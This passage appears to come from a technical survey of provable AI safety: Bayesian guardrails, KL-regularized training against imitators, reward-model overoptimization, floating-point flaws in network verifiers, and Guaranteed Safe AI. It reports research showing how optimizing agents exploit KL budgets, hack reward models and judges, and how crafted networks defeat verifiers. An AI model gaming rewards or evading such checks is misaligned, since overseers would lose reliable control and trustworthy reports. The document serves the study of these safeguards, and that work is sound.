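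P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In the proof, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over the bands, of the chance that training lands in a band multiplied by the dangerous share there. Each share is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

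Those figures are only illustrations, since neither factor can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Randomly initialized networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals very little about the bands that training reaches. Red-teamers could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't show that the value is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous outcome as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem gives no number for that chance, and the claim that it is small depends on separate, partly informal arguments about the two factors.

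Safety here is also relative to P_n. Suppose an answer has a real 20% chance of causing a disaster, but the data contain no sign of the danger, so under P_n releasing the answer doesn't change the risk. A perfectly trained Predictor would release it and still count as safe under the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle the separate question of whether P_n adequately reflects the relevant hazards.

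The bound needs a further assumption about P_n, that a system guarded by the exact posterior would stay within A_safe over its whole deployment. Checking each answer individually doesn't ensure this. If a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add up, a background risk of one in 1,000 becomes about 13%. If the assumption fails, the lowest-loss band is likely to be full of dangerous Predictors, since Predictors in that band closely resemble P_n. R_shell could then be close to 1, which would make the bound almost uninformative.

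The 2024 argument limits how much P_n is likely to understate the risk of harm. The probability of harm under P_n is a posterior-weighted average over theories, so it is at least the posterior on τ* multiplied by the true probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore understates the true risk by a factor of at most 1/(δ × P₀(τ*)). In the earlier example, that factor is 100 million. P_n may be far more accurate in practice, but showing that would require evidence about the data and the hazards in question.

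### Why both factors might be small

The case for a small R_shell applies to harms that no single mistake could cause. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of many users while the Predictor, acting as its guardrail, approves each reply. Suppose this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

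Bengio and colleagues call this an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. One mistaken belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. The errors would then occur together, as they did in the factory whose sensor was either perfect or dead all day, and the share of dangerous Predictors might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

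An appendix makes the argument geometrically, treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a d-dimensional space in which m dimensions matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the harmful dimensions account for m/d of the squared error on average, and large departures from that average are exponentially rare. With d = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, the average share is 1%, and the paper's formula puts the chance of a share of 2% or more below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. But if the network's errors effectively vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which is harmful, the same formula limits that chance only to 82%. A network uses the same weights to answer every question, so its effective number of dimensions could be far below the number of questions. The authors acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that many low-loss networks share.

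They argue that C_bad should be small because training contains no signal about which Predictors would cause harm once deployed. They call this property *consequence-invariance* and define it through symmetries. The definition requires training to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike whenever the relabelling of future events changes neither the past nor any prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses is one such relabelling.

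In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a value moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's own forecasts. A Predictor that obeys the mirror symmetry can't steer the value towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to exert an equal pull towards −5. Bengio and colleagues note that it could still steer the value towards 0, which the reflection leaves unchanged.

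Consequence-invariant training can still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if danger correlates with something that affects training, such as gradient size. The authors expect such correlations to be weak compared with the rarity of dangerous Predictors. They propose testing this by checking whether gradients and similar features can predict which Predictors fall into a stand-in for the dangerous set.

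A simpler result holds without the assumption about C_bad. If Q converges to P_n and the exact posterior behind the guardrail is safe enough, the deployed system's risk converges to an acceptable level. But this result doesn't rule out dangerous Predictors at any finite stage of training.

### Objections and responses

One objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that training uses a fixed dataset, so changing the world can't improve the current training score. They also forbid developers from choosing between versions based on what happened after release. Safety therefore depends on developers following this rule, because a company that released several versions and kept the one customers liked best would reintroduce a signal that rewards a system for its effects on the world.

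A related difficulty is that people can make a forecast true or false by acting on it. The design represents releasing an answer as an intervention in the world, so the Predictor can account for the effects without learning from them. If several answers would each prove correct once released, separate software chooses among them using explicit, audited rules.

The network might also contain information that it doesn't express. The design requires it to justify its predictions through statements in ordinary language, whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may never appear as statements. They argue that a harmful hidden process would still have to produce many coordinated errors, so how unlikely it is again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

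*The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) raises a problem for any argument based on training loss. Two models can agree on everything the training distribution covers and differ in safety elsewhere. A prior that favours the safe one must already contain the information about what is safe. The Scientist AI design is meant to avoid this by requiring training to give real weight to questions about harm, which helps only as far as those questions cover the situations in which the system could do damage.

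Published criticism mostly concerns the wider programme. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post that predates the 2026 paper, objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system and would supplement the Predictor's assessments with partly independent controls. Those controls would have to use evidence or assumptions that P_n lacks, because even a perfectly trained Predictor reproduces every error in P_n.

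## An imitation in place of the trusted policy

A guardrail checks an agent's actions one at a time. Developers of language models more often limit the whole policy, by training it to earn reward without moving far from a policy they already trust. The trusted policy is usually the behaviour of some group of people. Nobody can write that behaviour down, so developers measure the distance from a model trained to imitate those people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that using an imitation in place of the trusted policy can remove most of the protection.

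### What KL divergence measures

The standard measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ,

KL(π || ρ) = sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / ρ(a)).

This is the average evidence that π's behaviour gives an observer trying to tell whether π or ρ is acting. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The order of the policies matters because the average is over the first policy's behaviour.

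Suppose the reference policy deletes a user's files in one run in a million, and the agent deletes them in half of its runs. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats.

If the reference policy never deletes files, the divergence is infinite however rarely the agent does so.

Developers either subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward or set a budget for it. A budget of 0.1 nats lets the agent raise the chance of deletion from one in a million to at most about 1.2%, and a budget of 10 nats lets the agent raise it to about 76%. A small budget therefore keeps very unlikely actions unlikely, but it completely rules out only actions that the reference policy never takes.

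Other measures of distance can be worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A 1% limit on it would let an agent delete the files in 1% of runs even if the trusted policy never did. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. They conclude that KL divergence is the better measure and that the imitation causes the problem.

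### Close to the imitation, far from the original

Let τ be the trusted policy, ξ the imitation and π the agent. Training an imitator makes KL(τ || ξ) small, and the penalty makes KL(π || ξ) small, but the developer wants KL(π || τ) to be small. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that for any ε above zero, KL(π || τ) can be infinite even when the other two are at most ε.

The proof uses a coin. Suppose the trusted policy's coin never lands heads, while the imitation and the agent both use a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Then:

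- KL(π || ξ) = 0, because the two coins are identical.
- KL(τ || ξ) = ln(1 / 0.995) ≈ 0.005, because the trusted coin always lands tails.
- KL(π || τ) is infinite, because the agent's coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted one never does.

This settles the case ε = 0.01. For any other ε up to 1, a coin that lands heads with probability ε/2 works the same way, and for ε above 1, the coin for ε = 1 also works.

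If heads means deleting the files, the agent deletes them in one run in 200. Training hardly discourages this, because an imitator gets a large penalty for ruling out something the demonstrator does but almost none for leaving a little probability on something the demonstrator never does.

The proved claim limits the agent's divergence from the imitation, whereas the intended claim is about its divergence from the trusted policy. The proved limit carries over if, for example, the imitation never gives any behaviour more than c times the probability that the trusted policy gives it. The agent's divergence from the trusted policy is then at most its divergence from the imitation plus ln c. A Bayesian imitator guarantees only a lower limit. It gives every behaviour at least the trusted policy's probability multiplied by its own prior on that policy, but it can exceed the trusted policy's probability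 by any factor.

### A simple plan in a new situation

Theorem 1 shows how much an optimizer can gain from the missing upper limit. The imitator, ξ, is an ideal predictor called *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computable rule for continuing a sequence and halves a rule's prior for each extra bit in its program. Trusted people chose the first actions in the sequence, and ξ predicts what they would do next. The agent's utility function scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time.

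1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a plan with nearly the highest possible expected utility and follows it. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the utility function and a number that tells the search when to stop, plus a small constant amount of code.
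2. The second program's prior is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between them.
4. The same is true for every program the imitator considers. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total belief is therefore on programs that now maximize utility.
5. The imitator thus gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it. The optimizing policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits for the rest of the agent's life.

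The imitator has no data on what people do after E, so ruling out a simple pattern would be overconfident. Sampling from the imitator would be fairly safe. If Δ is 100 bits, the theorem only guarantees that a sample will follow the plan about once in 10^30 runs. But an optimizer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and a budget of 70 nats lets it follow the plan every time. Even a limit of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 70 nats over 700 tokens.

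The stopping number is the hardest part of Δ to interpret because it depends on the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues note that accepting a plan slightly further from the optimum allows a simpler stopping number. If the number only has to be accurate to within about 1%, most of the bits needed to describe it specify its order of magnitude. Specifying the order of magnitude takes roughly 20 bits even when the history had a probability of 2^(−1,000,000).

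### Why more data hardly helps

The amount of training data affects the bound only indirectly. With more data, fewer events are new, so the simplest new event takes more bits to describe. Proposition 2 shows that this number grows extremely slowly.

The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is always new when it happens. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, such as "one trillion", which is much shorter than a typical thirteen-digit number. An agent can imitate people until it reaches a step with such a number, then switch to its own plan. The imitation uses none of its budget. As t grows, the length of the shortest description among all numbers above t increases more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t. Cohen and colleagues compare the continued arrival of new events to the experience of self-driving cars, which keep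 meeting road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and an agent capable of finding the plan. It proves only that a policy with near-maximal utility exists within the budget. An ideal optimizer would do at least as well as that policy, but a real training run might never find it. The result implies danger only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with earlier work, including theorems on power-seeking.

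They defend the idealization by describing Solomonoff induction as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If it fails here, they argue, developers should worry about predictors that become more careful and open-minded. This is an argument by analogy, since a neural network might not favour short programs in the same way. They also ran an experiment to see whether something similar happens in practice.

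### A teacher who says nothing

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model close to the state of the art among pure predictors at the time. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network to adjust Mixtral's next-token probabilities as it wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

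The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either a high-reward strategy outweighed it or the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network that can't exceed a total budget for the conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to make the teacher say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for many replies. The agents used most of their budgets on the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the silence used little more of the budget. The 10-nat agents could establish the silence only some of the time. The 20-nat agents also removed the blank lines between speakers to fit in more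 replies.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized one:

| First policy against second | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the conversations' length but kept the total budgets the same, empty teacher turns stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents. The average divergence per token had halved, so it was a poor guide to how strange the behaviour was. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

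They also argue that the agents moved further from people than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of Mixtral, Mixtral must give that behaviour a probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They are probably right, but this is a guess about the training data, and the 10-nat agents weren't always silent.

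They write that "the result is not catastrophic, but it is bad", and they consider both Mixtral and the training process too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the argument. It does support the claim that an optimizer can, with only a small KL penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show.

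### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair is an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It uses the same cutoff rule as the stronger Bayesian guardrail, with parameter α, to select a set of credible theories about the demonstrator. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

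| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | 70% | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Forward it | 29% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Delete it | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 25% |

As with the guardrail, setting α far enough below the prior on the true policy makes it very likely that this policy always stays in the set. The imitator's probability for each action is then no higher than the trusted policy's. A smaller reference probability makes every logarithm in the divergence larger, so

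KL(π || imitator) ≥ KL(π || τ).

An agent that stays within a budget measured from this imitator also stays within that budget when it is measured from the trusted policy. If the trusted policy never deletes an email, the imitator never does either, so the agent cannot delete one under any finite budget.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has no acceptable action and must stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. Requests therefore become rarer, although they may never end.

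In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to a travel agency's clients and considered about 531,000 theories about the behavior of the agent who normally does this job. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. If all the theories start out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is vacuous because the total it bounds can't exceed the number of steps. The small number of requests is encouraging, but it is a simulation result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

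The repair also needs realizability, and developers must estimate the prior on the true policy to choose α. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant theories. They add that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human performance.

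*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with any models whose output probabilities can be computed. It draws an output from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. The developer chooses s but doesn't need to know which models are safest. For example, with three models, s = 2 and R = 10, if two of the models each have a risk of one in a million, the method's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

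This method replaces a prior on the true policy with the assumption that enough of the models are safe. It also needs their outputs to overlap, because less overlap makes each attempt more likely to fail. Ten attempts all fail about 3% of the time if each has a 30% chance of success, but about 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Their guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up over many interactions.

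### When reward errors have heavy tails

Limiting divergence from the trusted policy itself may still not protect what the developer values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the measured reward as the true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the measured reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

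Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3), so it exceeds a million with probability 10^(−18). An agent that raises the latter probability to one in 10,000 adds at least about 100 to its average reward (0.0001 × 1,000,000), but its divergence from the reference can be as low as 0.003 nats. If the extreme rewards are all due to errors, the user gains nothing. With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 100 nats.

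Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward above any chosen target and a divergence from the reference policy below any chosen limit. If the errors cause the heavy tail, that policy's true value may be no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty on divergence lets the true value grow without limit.

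These theorems show that bad policies exist, but the paper acknowledges that training may not find them. In its tests of two open reward models, rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for inputs with unusually high rewards on one of the models found no way to exploit it at low KL divergence. If a policy used the best input from that search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average reward by only about 0.02.

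The independence premise is less plausible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies against reward models that had learned from a "gold" model standing in for human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have low true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

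### Tests from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. In the example with rewards above a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 23 nats, compared with 0.003 for KL. They prove that bounding the Rényi divergence limits how far the average measured reward can rise, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The theorem doesn't show that the true value rises too.

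They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained another model to exploit a reward model with token strings that didn't have to make sense. These results favour the Rényi penalty, but part of its advantage may come from being stricter, because the researchers gave every penalty the same weight and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL.

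Other tests of ordinary KL penalties have had mixed results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%. It reached 67.8% with their own method, which steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly. But when a fixed rule checked a smaller model's answers, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

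*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports no such benefit for Llama-3.1-8B. According to a stronger judge, its policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) adds that a penalty ties the model to its reference's mix of good and bad answers, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, the reference's mix was worse, and a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

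## A formal model in place of the deployed machine

The theorems so far describe an AI system by its policy, as if a machine would carry out that policy exactly. A deployed system is a program on particular hardware, and it acts on a world that no model describes completely. A proof about the program's mathematical description therefore applies to the deployed system only under a transfer condition, even when the description and the program look almost identical. Arithmetic is the clearest example, because neural-network verifiers usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the networks run on computers that round.

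### Networks that round

An image classifier is *robust* at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of it. A verifier tries to prove this for all those images, which testing can't do. But computers store most numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 (2^24) gives 16,777,216 again.

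A statement that is true over the real numbers can be false on a computer, because computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their internal values. SoftSign turns x into x / (|x| + 1), and over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The value falls because the computer rounds the second denominator up, so the denominator grows by 3.8 millionths and the numerator by only 2.9 millionths.

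*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) first showed that floating-point errors could systematically defeat a verifier. Jia and Rinard trained small networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They changed the brightness of a test image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust there, then searched nearby for an image that the network classified differently when run. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, with at least one success for each of the five ways they ran the network. All of these images lay at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the result is little evidence about ordinary images.

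A more cautious verifier might leave enough room for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this idea on a method that overestimates how sensitive a network is. The *margin* is the lead of the network's top-scoring class over another class, and the *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The method certifies an image if, for every other class,

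margin > L × ε.

With a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the answer stays the same.

Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that does its own calculations with exact fractions. Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained networks and found them only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. Murray found none among ordinary test images at the standard distances.

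Murray then altered the networks to add a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers the two changes almost exactly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

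The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it doesn't examine the rounding. For the original networks, the transfer condition held in practice because the rounding errors happened to be tiny. Someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network can't assume the same.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

No larger value of L solves the problem. Rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, whereas L × ε shrinks to nothing as they approach each other. Murray's certifier therefore adds a separate term:

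margin > L × ε + E.

Here E is an upper bound on how much rounding can reduce the margin, at the image and at every other image within ε. E may overstate the rounding error but can't understate it, so the substitution becomes conservative. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and it approved nothing on the altered networks at the standard distances.

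Because of the extra caution, the tool certifies fewer images. The table gives the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. The figures in the "with measurements" column rely on a tighter estimate of the rounding, made using a high-precision run of the network. ERAN is the only other public verifier Murray knows of that allows for rounding in networks of this size.

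| Test images | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

ERAN's task was slightly easier because it had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image. CIFAR-10 is the hard case for Murray's method because its inputs are large compared with the changes under test, and rounding error grows with the size of the inputs. In 64-bit arithmetic, both tools certified the same number of images as they did over the real numbers.

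Most other leading verifiers still assume real arithmetic. Murray's theory assumes standard rounding and does not cover specialized chips or software that fuses several operations into one. The certifier's guarantees were vacuous at 16-bit precision. The certifier is also an unverified Python program, separate from the computer-checked proof of the method.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. The hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch can all change the order in which a computer adds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of it. They expect that a sound verifier will have to make strong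 assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

Another approach is to verify the code that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight automatic program checkers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the checkers gave the right verdict on 11% of them and the wrong verdict on 3%, leaving most undecided. The checkers couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

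Floating-point arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because its rules are public and exact. A theorist can use them to calculate how far a computer's results depart from real-number arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for an AI system that acts in the physical world.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for proving things about such systems comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They compare AI to aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to show quantitatively that they are safe. Their design has three components, each of which can be weaker or stronger:

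| Component | Its job | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predict how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained black-box simulator | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Define which effects are acceptable | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | A hand-written formal definition covering many kinds of harm |
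| Verifier | Show that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Ad hoc tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The Bayesian guardrail is one version of this design, and its world model is a posterior over theories. The verifier, like the guardrail, can check outputs one at a time, so nobody has to analyse the AI's neural network.

The proved claim is that the system meets the specification in the world model. It transfers to the real system if the model allows for everything that could happen and the specification excludes everything that people would count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to weaken the first condition. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

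(1 − ε)^n.

For a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula applies only if ε is valid at each step, whatever happened on the earlier ones.

Finding a trustworthy ε is harder than using the formula. Engineers might measure how often a model fails in normal operation, but the AI's plans may not resemble normal operation. An optimizer searching for plans that do well in the model will tend to find ones that exploit the model's mistakes, as the factory robot did with its magnet.

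### Theorems with imperfect premises

Even so, a theorem can be useful when its premises are not exactly true. Suppose somebody proved that a robot always obeys a stop command under Newtonian physics. Newtonian physics is false, but its errors are tiny at the speeds of a factory robot, so the theorem would still be good evidence that the robot obeys. This defence works when we can estimate the premise's error and show that the conclusion tolerates an error of that size, as Murray does for rounding by adding an extra term.

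Dalrymple and colleagues draw an analogy to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The theory was never exact, so engineers added safety margins. The analogy is limited because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may search for conditions that its designers forgot to model.

They also reply that the objection to imperfect world models applies to every approach to AI safety, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Test results, for instance, carry over only if deployment resembles the tests. A world model at least makes such beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects formal models but trusts test results without question. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and people may trust a proof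 more than its weakest assumption justifies.

### How exact a world model has to be

Andrew Dickson contends that nobody has produced such a proof for a physically deployed system, citing the Perseverance Mars lander. Formal verification helped to ensure that its onboard software would run without internal bugs, but proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a defective transistor would stop the software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers must still convince people that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they put that effort directly into working out what could go wrong.

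Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to both in the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows every outcome that could happen, and perhaps some that couldn't. Where people's behaviour is unpredictable, the model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the system must then be safe under each of them.

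The same reply applies to Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the starting state of the world. A model needs such data to predict one exact future, but it may not need them just to limit the range of possible futures.

Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people. A crude model can therefore be good enough for a task, but as Ammann says, this one had no certified limit on its error, so it isn't a sound overapproximation. Losing an occasional point does no damage, but a safety proof has to cover even the rare bounce that the springs get wrong.

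Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can be as dangerous as the most alarming scenarios suggest, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. In those scenarios, an AI reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require an accurate understanding of the world. But a planner only needs to find one route to its goal that it can predict well, and can avoid situations it doesn't understand, while a verifier has to cover every route the AI might take. The AI's knowledge might also exist only inside a network that nobody can read, whereas the strong versions of the proposal require a model that people can audit.

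### Making the proof easier

The framework's supporters have several ways to reduce what the verifier must prove, including shortening the period the proof covers. Dickson predicts that guarantees will last only for short periods, and Ammann answers that short periods may be enough. In a design called the *black-box simplex architecture*, a capable but untrusted controller runs a machine, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. The verifier checks only that, over the next couple of steps, the machine will stay in a state from which the trusted controller can bring it back to safety. If that check fails, the trusted controller takes over. A separate monitor can also compare the world with the model and hand control to the trusted controller when the two don't match.

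This works well for a machine with a safe fallback. It is harder for a self-driving car, which can't simply switch off in traffic, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such systems need a backup designed for their use. Some actions have no fallback, because no backup controller can recall a dangerous message once it is sent or a dangerous organism once it is released.

Advocates can also aim for a proven limit on the probability of failure. Dickson complains that they promise failure rates of zero, but Ammann calls the choice between certainty and guesswork a false one, since a proof can also establish that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Such a limit is less useful against a determined attacker, who can try hundreds of times. In that case, the limit must be far lower or apply to the whole series of attempts.

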